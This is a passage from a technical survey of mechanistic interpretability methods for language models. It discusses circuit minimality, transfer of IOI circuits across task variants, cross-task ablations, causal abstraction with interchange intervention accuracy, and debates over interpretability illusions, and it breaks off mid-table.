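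These guarantees cover faithfulness and size, and several different circuits can meet them. The toy example shows how many subset-minimal circuits a network can have even when the proof covers every input. The guarantees also apply only to the region around the chosen images. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification tools cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

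Finding a minimal circuit takes more work under stronger notions of minimality. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how this work grows with the size of the network and introduces quasi-minimality. A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit quickly, and would need about 15 faithfulness tests for a network with 32,500 edges. Deleting edges one at a time needs about 32,500 tests, and repeating this until no single edge can be removed may take on the order of a billion.

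Finding the smallest circuit is much harder. Even with a complete list of blocking sets, choosing the smallest collection that overlaps every one of them is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is efficient in every case. Basic questions about finding circuits are intractable even in simple, classic network designs, and accepting approximate answers doesn't generally make them tractable.

A similar problem arises for networks of simplified biological neurons. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) defines a "degenerate circuit" as a part of a neural circuit that can show the same behaviour as the whole. It distinguishes between degenerate circuits from which nothing can be removed and those of the smallest possible size. It also defines a "vital set" as a set of neurons that shares a member with every degenerate circuit, which is closely related to a blocking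 set. The PSPACE-hard problems in the title are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

Such results concern the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier than that. Hadad and colleagues could sometimes certify that a circuit in their image models was as small as possible. In large language models, though, a circuit reported as the smallest is usually only the smallest that a particular search found, so failing to find a rival is weak evidence that none exists.

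### Choosing among circuits that pass

Chen and colleagues respond by giving up the claim that a circuit is unique. A circuit can still be useful if it helps predict what the model will do on new inputs, or if changing it changes the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Pluralists about mechanisms will probably welcome this, but it means giving up the claim that the circuit contains the whole mechanism. Deleting one sufficient circuit also won't reliably remove an ability from a model if another can take over.

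Another response is to rank rivals by more than their test scores. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from a case in which Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. gave apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model. They propose a list of "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which are properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. These include simplicity, accuracy on data that were unavailable when the explanation was devised, and connecting observations that would otherwise seem unrelated.

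They define the last of these mathematically. For an explanation $E$ and observations $x_1, x_2, \dots$, co-explanation is

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, x_2, \dots \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Unification is the average of co-explanation over the observations that might have occurred. Suppose someone explains an induction head as a general detector of repetition. This explanation gives a probability of 0.5 that ablating the head harms both IOI and the completion of repeated phrases, and 0.5 that it harms neither. Separate explanations for the two tasks, each giving a 0.5 probability of harm, would give a probability of 0.25 that both are harmed. If ablation does harm both, the single explanation has a co-explanation of $\log 2$, or one bit, and the separate explanations have none.

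Simplicity is harder to apply because different measures of it can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation from the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The three-edge IOI circuit is nearly 400 times simpler than circuit A by edge count, but it makes more mistakes and probably works by a method that the intact model doesn't use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose that a good explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves the balance between its accuracy and its complexity. The original greater-than circuit does poorly by this standard, since about half of its edges could be removed with almost no loss of performance.

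A tie-breaker makes sense only if at most one of the explanations is correct. When two circuits both operate in the intact model, as both kidneys filter the blood, choosing the simpler one would leave out part of the mechanism.

A researcher who still wants a single circuit can try to fix the inputs, the output measure, the units, the replacement values and the definition of minimality in advance, so that only one circuit qualifies. The Edge Pruning results suggest that a stricter output measure helps. But no set of such choices can separate two heads that do exactly the same thing, and each choice made only to exclude rival circuits makes the circuit's boundary depend more on the researcher.

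Rival circuits can also make different predictions, and then an experiment can decide between them. If the three-edge circuit works by counting names, it should not favor either name in a sentence that mentions Mary and John twice each. A clear preference in the intact model would show that the model uses something besides these counts.

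## Tests across inputs, tasks and trained models

The claim that certain heads are the mechanism for IOI also covers sentences nobody has tried. If the phenomenon determines which components belong to the mechanism, replacing Mary and John with Alice and Bob should not change those components, but changing the task may. Researchers test this by finding a circuit on one set of inputs and running it on another. Often it isn't obvious beforehand which changes are irrelevant to the phenomenon.

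### Seven versions of IOI

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Seven are variants of IOI: Mary named first, John named first, both orders mixed, an extra filler sentence, three people, "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names, and a passive version. For each variant they used EAP-IG, a refinement of the gradient method EAP, to rank the model's edges, and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then ran each circuit on the test sentences of other variants. A transfer fails if the shortfall

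$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

is larger than the difference that resampling the test sentences would produce. Here $f$ is faithfulness, $C_i$ is the circuit found on variant $i$, and $D_j$ is the test set of variant $j$.

They compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In 43 pairs both circuits transferred, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. For IOI the figures were 3, 14 and 4. These are some of the IOI scores in GPT-2 small, where 1 would match the intact model:

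| Circuit found on | Mary first | John first | Both orders | Letters | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary first | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| John first | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Both orders | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Letters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The Mary-first circuit fails on John-first sentences, scoring 0.52 compared with the John-first circuit's 0.85. But it scores only 0.59 on Mary-first sentences, so it may just be a poor circuit. The John-first circuit beats the passive circuit on passive sentences by a wide margin. Rai and colleagues interpret one-way transfer as a sign that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap. Given scores like these, another possible explanation for some of the 86 pairs is that one search found a better circuit than the other.

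The change from names to letters is more convincing, because the two circuits fail on each other's sentences in all three models. In GPT-2 small they share 30% of their combined edges, compared with 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same variant. Rai and colleagues take such pairs as their strongest evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. Some doubt remains, because the John-first circuit, which comes from sentences with ordinary names, handles both kinds of sentence fairly well. It scores 0.77 on letters and 0.85 on names in both orders, and it is no bigger than the other two circuits.

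The passive variant of the IOI task uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by", where Mary is the giver and not the indirect object. Yet in Llama, the Mary-first and passive variants were the only pair of IOI variants that transferred in both directions. Removing the grammatical role the task is named after made less difference than calling people X and Y. This fits the suggestion that the phenomenon is really a preference for the name that occurs once.

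### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues also searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on data that deliberately mixed IOI with sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. The circuit found on sequence completion alone scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than having no circuit, and the circuit found on IOI alone scored 0.24 on sequence completion. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both, at least as high as the circuit found on each task alone. Of its edges, 27% were in both single-task circuits, 39% only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence-completion circuit, and 2% in neither.

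So a circuit can have a high faithfulness score without being a single mechanism. Most, but not all, of the other mixtures gave similar results. When Rai and colleagues used plain EAP on Llama, a circuit for a mixture of arithmetic and "entity binding" (recalling which object is in which box) scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding.

When a dataset hides two mechanisms, the model's activity may show how to divide the examples. Rai and colleagues list the edges that matter most for each example, group examples with similar lists, and look for a separate circuit in each group. On the mixture of IOI and sequence completion, this produced seven groups, none of which mixed the two tasks. The IOI groups partly matched the variants, with one group for three people and two for letters.

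The method did less well within a single task. It separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. The new circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of those pairs, while random grouping of the examples showed a boundary in two. For the remaining pairs, grouping by edges was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups themselves in these tests because their automatic criterion produced too many. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, and a person still has to decide how finely to divide a task.

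### Rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether differences between circuits reflect differences between mechanisms. It varies how often the words in a copying task appear in the training data, which should be irrelevant to copying them. Each sequence contains five random words, a target, ten more random words, and the first five again, and the model must then produce the target. All the words in a sequence come from one of four frequency bands or, in a control condition, from all four in proportion to their frequency. To rule out other explanations, the study uses only whole lowercase words and matches the bands for word length.

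They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, under five conditions with three fresh samples of words each, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 36.6%, while circuits from different samples of the same band had an overlap of only 38.5%. Nearly all of the difference between bands therefore arose without any change in frequency.

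Next, they took the edges that appeared in all five conditions as a core and added the edges found in only one band. If those edges did something special for rare words, they should help with rare words much more than with common ones. The measure was

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the band's own sequences}}$$

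which is 1 if the edges help equally everywhere. It ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, where the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others. The same number of random edges raised it by only 0.01. Very few of the band-specific edges, about 1%, appeared in all three samples. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the pattern "phantom specialization".

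A small advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 remained for the home band. It was statistically significant with resample ablation but not with zero or mean ablation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the resampling. In the three larger models, the zero-ablation result only weakly supports this explanation, because accuracy fell to near chance and left little advantage to detect.

In another test, they replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from another sequence, either in the same band or a different one. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, and equally often for both kinds of swap. However, they made the swaps in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows that the models store the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence about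 how the models find it.

### Keeping a component or keeping an edge

The choice between testing nodes and testing edges, which Miller and colleagues raised for the IOI circuit, also matters here. Edge-level evaluation keeps normal activations only on the selected edges. Source-level evaluation keeps them on every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit includes at least one of those edges, so a head with 50 outgoing edges keeps all 50 even if the circuit contains only one.

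For the core edges in the largest Pythia model, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. Across the five models, the gap ranged from 22 to 85 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the higher scores as inflated and recommend edge-level evaluation. They are right if the researcher claims to have found the connections. But a researcher who claims only to have found the relevant heads and MLPs is making a source-level claim, which scored well here. Chen and colleagues' rival IOI circuits also matched more closely in their components than in their edges. A boundary around components seems easier to reproduce than one around edges, partly because it is less detailed.

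### Different circuits and different mechanisms

Rai and colleagues conclude that a model can use several mechanisms for a single task, which is compatible with Bayat Makou and colleagues' conclusion that seemingly different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Changing a word's frequency doesn't change the copying rule, but in the letters variant every candidate follows the same word, "Person", so the model may need a different way to tell the candidates apart.

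Both studies also show that overlap is a poor guide. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways and 55% for pairs that transferred one way. The seven pairs that failed in both directions had a lower median, 45%, but even they shared far more edges than random sets would. Transfer is the better test, though Rai and colleagues' allowance for noise covers the choice of test sentences but not the variation between searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated every search three times and found that circuits with very different edges performed almost identically on each other's samples.

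A partial repeat of the study used subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are" despite a misleading noun between the subject and the verb. Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99. In the copying task, the four larger models had larger circuits for low-frequency words than for high-frequency ones. This difference did not recur for agreement, so it probably isn't a general effect of rare words.

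### A circuit for one prompt

Explaining the answer to one prompt at a time might avoid the problem of mixed tasks. Wu and Barez (2026) tried this in *Query Circuits* for IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice exam questions, and found that the scores from a single prompt are too noisy to pick out the right edges. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, a circuit found from one IOI sentence recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on that sentence. A circuit of the same size found from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of performance on the dataset.

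Their solution is to find one circuit from the prompt and others from paraphrases of it, and to keep whichever works best on the original prompt. They score each circuit by

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{circuit}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

where $m_{\text{model}}$ and $m_{\text{circuit}}$ are the scores of the model and the circuit on the prompt, and $m_{\text{corrupted}}$ is the model's score on a corrupted version. A circuit that overshoots loses as much as one that falls equally short. On exam questions, the best of ten circuits averaged about 0.6 with only 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Using the original question alone, the search needed about 52% of the edges to do as well.

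A circuit's success on one prompt rules out very little, even though one prompt is enough to define a phenomenon if a phenomenon is just a set of inputs and an output measure. A circuit that promoted "Mary" whatever the sentence said could score perfectly on a sentence whose answer is "Mary", and only tests on other sentences would reveal the problem. One prompt also gives only one number to match, so the best of ten candidate circuits may match it partly by luck.

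Wu and Barez's own method relies on other prompts. For IOI, the "paraphrases" were nine other IOI sentences picked at random, so the best circuit for a sentence about Mary could come from a sentence about Alice. This makes sense only if the model uses much the same mechanism for both sentences. In one example, 66 edges appeared in the 500-edge circuit for IOI as a whole and in all the circuits for one sentence. Another 23 were in all of these except the circuit found from the original sentence. A researcher may still want to explain a single answer, perhaps because a doctor has to decide whether to trust it, but the evidence for the explanation has to come from similar prompts.

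Some variation between prompts may be systematic. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits fell into families associated with different sentence templates. The same name mover head could also carry different internal signals in different templates while doing the same job. The circuits for two prompts can therefore contain the same heads but have different signals passing between those heads.

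### Double dissociation

All these tests check whether a circuit works where it should. A further test is whether damaging it leaves other abilities intact, as expected if it belongs specifically to one task. Neuropsychologists ask the same question about brain damage. If a patient can no longer read but still recognises faces, the damage may have hit a part needed only for reading, or reading may just be more easily disrupted. A second patient who can read but no longer recognises faces makes the latter explanation much less likely. In this pattern, called a double dissociation, one lesion impairs task A but spares task B, and another does the reverse.

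Bayat Makou and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers that they trained to follow two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in layers 1 to 3 impaired copying but not recall from the table, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse.

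In these six models, circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. Edges found for one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they exist, which makes its failure to find any for rare and common words more meaningful. This was an easy test, though, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only models in which the two routes were clearly separable.

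Even a perfect double dissociation gives little evidence of where either mechanism ends. Ablating every head in three layers can show that copying depends on at least one of those heads, but two or three of them might do all the copying.

### Ablating one task's circuit and testing another

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran cross-task ablations on five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. For each example they took the top 10% of units, and a task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of its examples. They then zero-ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit for task B, then

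$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \text{average of } \Delta_A^B \text{ over the other tasks}$$

They did this for whole components (heads and MLPs) and for single MLP neurons, using two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Consistency in the table is the median share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

| Units | Search method | Consistency | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
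|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components are much the same from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit harms performance on a task nearly as much as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits are far more specific, though few of their neurons recur across examples. The exception is indirect object identification (IOI), where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This is not very surprising, since these circuits contain only MLP neurons and IOI relies heavily on attention heads.

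A large specificity gap is weaker evidence than a double dissociation. It averages over the other tasks, so a few pairs of tasks may not dissociate at all. The gap can also be large even when removing either task's circuit impairs the other task.

Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For addition, this removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the supposedly exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

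The components in a circuit depended more on the search method than on the task. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%.

### Parts that belong to several circuits

Earlier studies had found that circuits for different tasks overlap, and treated this as a discovery about how models work. Li and Subramani report that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for the IOI task and a task about coloured objects, and found that they shared 78% of their attention heads. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) studied operations that edit strings of text. They found that similar operations had overlapping circuits, and that they could combine circuits to represent more complex operations. This second result suggests that the parts keep their functions in a new combination,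 which overlap alone does not show.

Both studies interpreted the shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani object that a component may appear in two circuits only because every task needs it, and that comparing only related tasks can't rule this out. Their component circuits overlapped even for tasks as different as addition and science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLPs and three attention heads belonged to all six circuits. One of those heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, whatever the task.

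A circuit can share components with another circuit and still have a real boundary. The throat, for example, is part of the mechanisms for both breathing and swallowing, and both are real. Mechanisms can overlap if we tell them apart by the phenomena they produce. But a network whose circuits share components is not a set of separate pieces, one for each ability, any of which an engineer could remove without harming the rest.

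When tasks share parts, background conditions also become harder to exclude. Researchers could require every part of a mechanism to be specific to the phenomenon, but the boundary would then depend on which tasks they compare. A head used for both IOI and coloured objects looks specific to IOI if the other task is addition, but not if it is coloured objects. Without that requirement, the 14 MLPs belong to all six mechanisms, and perhaps to the mechanism of almost everything the model does. Researchers could instead report how widely a model uses each part, without judging whether the part belongs to a mechanism, but mechanisms would then have no sharp boundary.

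### Training, scale and other models

A circuit's boundary may also change as a model learns. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a study by Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed circuits for IOI and for continuing ordered sequences through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The individual components changed, but the algorithm remained stable. If so, a list of heads describes one model at one point in training, while the arrangement of roles persists even as different heads fill them.

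There is little later evidence on training. Li and Subramani tracked OLMo-2-1B through pretraining and found that its circuits were most consistent between examples during the first 32 billion tokens and became less consistent afterwards. They could conclude little about whether those circuits mattered, because the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training.

Edges seem to mark a circuit's boundary less reliably in larger models. The share of a copying circuit's edges that appeared in all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest Pythia model to 27% in the largest, even though band-specific edges transferred better in the largest. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that bigger models have more redundant routes, so the search can arrive at different ones. With only five models, they can't separate the effect of size from the effects of layer and head counts or skill at the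 task.

Different models can also need circuits of very different sizes for the same behaviour. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied whether models predict a living thing or an object as the next word. "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" should be followed by an object or event. Reaching 85% faithfulness took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in three other models. Punzo and colleagues searched only on sentence pairs that the model had completed as expected, about half of the total, so the circuits explain the preference only in cases where it appears. Repeating the search on new samples gave nearly the same edges, with an overlap of 80% to 100%. But the circuits transferred unevenly to other tests of animacy, so a circuit's boundary can be stable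 across samples and still depend on the sentence template.

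## Tests of whether a circuit carries out a proposed algorithm

Knowing which attention heads make up a circuit does not explain how they solve the task. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. In indirect object identification (IOI), the problem is to name the indirect object, the proposed algorithm is to discard the repeated name and output the other, and the parts are attention heads. In Pythia models, the heads in the IOI circuit changed during training while the algorithm stayed the same, so the heads and the algorithm need separate evidence.

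These levels constrain each other. The algorithm has to produce the behaviour, and something in the network has to correspond to each of its steps. Researchers can therefore justify including a component by showing that it carries a quantity the algorithm needs, without relying on a cut-off.

### Swapping an intermediate result

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates its test with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x + y$ and then adds $z$. If a set of units $L$ holds $x + y$, then giving those units the activations they had on another input should replace $x + y$ with that input's sum and leave $z$ unchanged. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patch, and the algorithm predicts its exact output. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6)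 as the source of the activations, the network should output $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$.

One such result is weak evidence, as the outputs for the base (1, 2, 3) show:

| What $L$ holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ | 9 | 9 |
| $x + y$ | 12 | 12 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 18 |

An output of 12 from the first source fits two different algorithms, but the second source distinguishes them. The full test runs the procedure on all million ordered pairs of inputs and repeats it for the units that are supposed to hold $z$. If every output matches the algorithm's, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that for every intervention on the algorithm's intermediate values, there is an intervention on the network with the same effect.

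Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the share of interventions that do. For one intermediate variable $V$, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{b} \sum_{s} \mathbb{1}\left[ N^{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A^{V \leftarrow s}(b) \right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $N^{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ when the activations at $L$ come from source $s$, and $A^{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. The general definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) allows $k$ variables, each with its own source, and averages over $n^{k+1}$ combinations.

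A network can give all the right answers and still fail a test of whether it carries out the proposed algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is correct on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs but matches the algorithm on only 26 of 32 interventions, an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25%. Further training raised its IIA to 100% without changing its answers, so the two versions could not have been told apart by their answers alone.

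A high IIA is better evidence that $L$ contains a variable than that $L$ contains only the units needed to hold it. If $L$ holds $x + y$, adding units that carry another variable, such as $z$, would change the results in the table, but adding units that have no effect on the output would not.

### When any map is allowed

A network may spread $x + y$ over many neurons that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search (DAS) handles this by rotating the activations into new coordinates, swapping some of the coordinates, and rotating back. It learns the rotation by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's.

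Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
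- In each layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every activation identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can pair each activation with the values the algorithm would have on that input. It can also pair each swapped value with an activation that makes the network produce the required output. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network's own computation hardly matters. This problem is separate from the one Méloux and colleagues (2025) raised by showing that several algorithms can align with one network.

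Sutter and colleagues also learned such maps in practice. Their IOI algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern "A and B ... A gave to" or "A and B ... B gave to". With a non-linear map, they reached 100% IIA on untrained, randomly initialised Pythia models. On the version with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

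The choice of map also affected where a variable seemed to be. In a small network that took two pairs of inputs and judged whether both pairs or neither contained equal inputs, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the first two layers but much less well in the third. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps. The non-linear results therefore gave no reason to exclude the third layer from the variable's location, as a researcher using only linear maps would have done.

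Sutter and colleagues do not recommend giving up causal abstraction. They advise restricting the map to linear functions when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, a trade-off that earlier research on probes (classifiers trained to read information from activations) never settled. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's IIA followed the model's real progress much more closely than the non-linear map's did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument for linearity. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned some of the task.

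Maps can also be tested on new inputs. The non-linear maps worked on unseen sentences but failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. An untrained copy of the network is another useful control, because a match that is equally good before training is not evidence of what the network learned. Both checks can reveal that a match depends too much on the map rather than the network, but neither identifies the correct map.

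### A direction that works only when patched

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input. The network computes three hidden values from a number $x$, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output, because the output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0.

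Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. This changes the sum $h_1 + h_2$ from 1 to 5 and keeps the difference $h_1 - h_2$ at 1. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the direction carried $x$. But $h_2$ is 0 on both inputs, and the patch makes it nonzero only because $h_1$ differs between them. Copying both $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the run on 5 gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

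The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. On IOI sentences, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about whether to avoid the first name or the second. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that carries this signal, once inside the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and once in the residual stream just after that layer. They then split the MLP direction into a part that the layer's output weights pass on and a part that they don't, and the residual stream direction into a part that affects the queries of the three name movers and a part that doesn't. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patch reversed the average preference between the two names.

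| What they patched | Inside the layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its unreadable part | 0% | 13.9% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all the patches give similar results except the patch of the unreadable part. In the MLP, one direction seems to carry much of the signal, but patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer.

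This violates the matching condition, which requires activity during an intervention to resemble activity on ordinary inputs. The MLP's output hardly depended on the order of the names before the patch, but afterwards it depended strongly on the order, and in the opposite direction. No ordinary sentence had produced such an output, even though the amount copied along the chosen direction came from a real sentence.

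The problem is probably common. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues argue that whenever two components communicate through the residual stream, any MLP between them is likely to contain a misleading direction. When they replaced an MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found such a direction, and its effect was stronger than before. A researcher who relied on patching these directions could mistakenly add every MLP between the two components to the circuit.

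Editing a model's knowledge raises the same difficulty. The ROME method changes the weights of one MLP so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. Earlier work found that these edits succeed even in layers that don't appear to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in many layers a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that most of its effect depends on the unreadable part of that direction. Changing a fact by editing a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer is part of the mechanism for recalling it.

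### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real inputs make activations vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a valid direction may have a large component with no effect on those layers.

They try to show this with $h_3$ in the copying network. The readable part of that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching 5 into 1 with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the right answer. But Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1, and scaling the vector to that length gives 5. The readable part of the misleading direction then also gives 5, because the network's only output reads a single direction. So the test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, though for a different reason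 from the one Wu and colleagues give. The test can be more informative in an MLP that writes to 768 dimensions, which can read many directions.

Requiring patched activations to be natural doesn't settle the matter either. Patching $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5), a combination that no input produces, since $h_1$ and $h_3$ are always equal. Each of these values is normal by itself, whereas the misleading patch sets $h_2$, which is otherwise always 0, to 2. But this difference depends on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues point out that the hidden layer can be rotated so that the misleading direction carries the signal. In those coordinates, patching $h_3$ switches on a value that is otherwise always 0.

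For GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues therefore rely on the assumption that "model components are meaningful boundaries for mechanistic explanation". Heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work, and a rotation that removed the appearance of an illusion would have to mix them. They also consider whether the MLP really carries the position signal, in two directions whose effects cancel. They think this unlikely because the misleading direction still appears when the weights are random, and because exact cancellation in every intervening MLP would be a strange coincidence.

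Wu and colleagues also object that the effect in the MLP is too small to count as any kind of discovery, because patching the direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They note that halving a logit difference can mean very little, since lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve it. But the average logit difference here started at about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction is substantial. Makelov and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal and that three with effects of this size could together change the answer.

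The experiments in the reply complicate the boundary of the IOI circuit. Wu and colleagues used DAS to find the position signal at different points in layer 8. IIA was about 11% in the stream entering the layer, 48% in the output of its attention heads and 69% in the stream leaving it. In the original circuit, the only S-inhibition heads in this layer are 8.6 and 8.10. Leaving out either of them lowered IIA more than leaving out any other head, but the two together reached an IIA of less than 20%, and no head alone exceeded 0%. Wu and colleagues conclude that all the heads in the layer help to carry the signal. IIA counts only changed answers, so a head that scores 0% may still shift the logits without reversing them, as the MLP direction did.

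### Checking the steps as well as the answer

IIA compares final outputs, so it doesn't directly check whether the network's intermediate activations agree with the algorithm's intermediate values. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that test this agreement directly. The paper divides the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations after step $i$ into the algorithm's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations. In the table, $t$ is the whole network, $t_{\le i}$ is the network up to step $i$, $t_{>i}$ is the rest, and $h_i$ and $h_{\le i}$ are the corresponding parts of the algorithm.

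| Condition | What should be equal |
|---|---|
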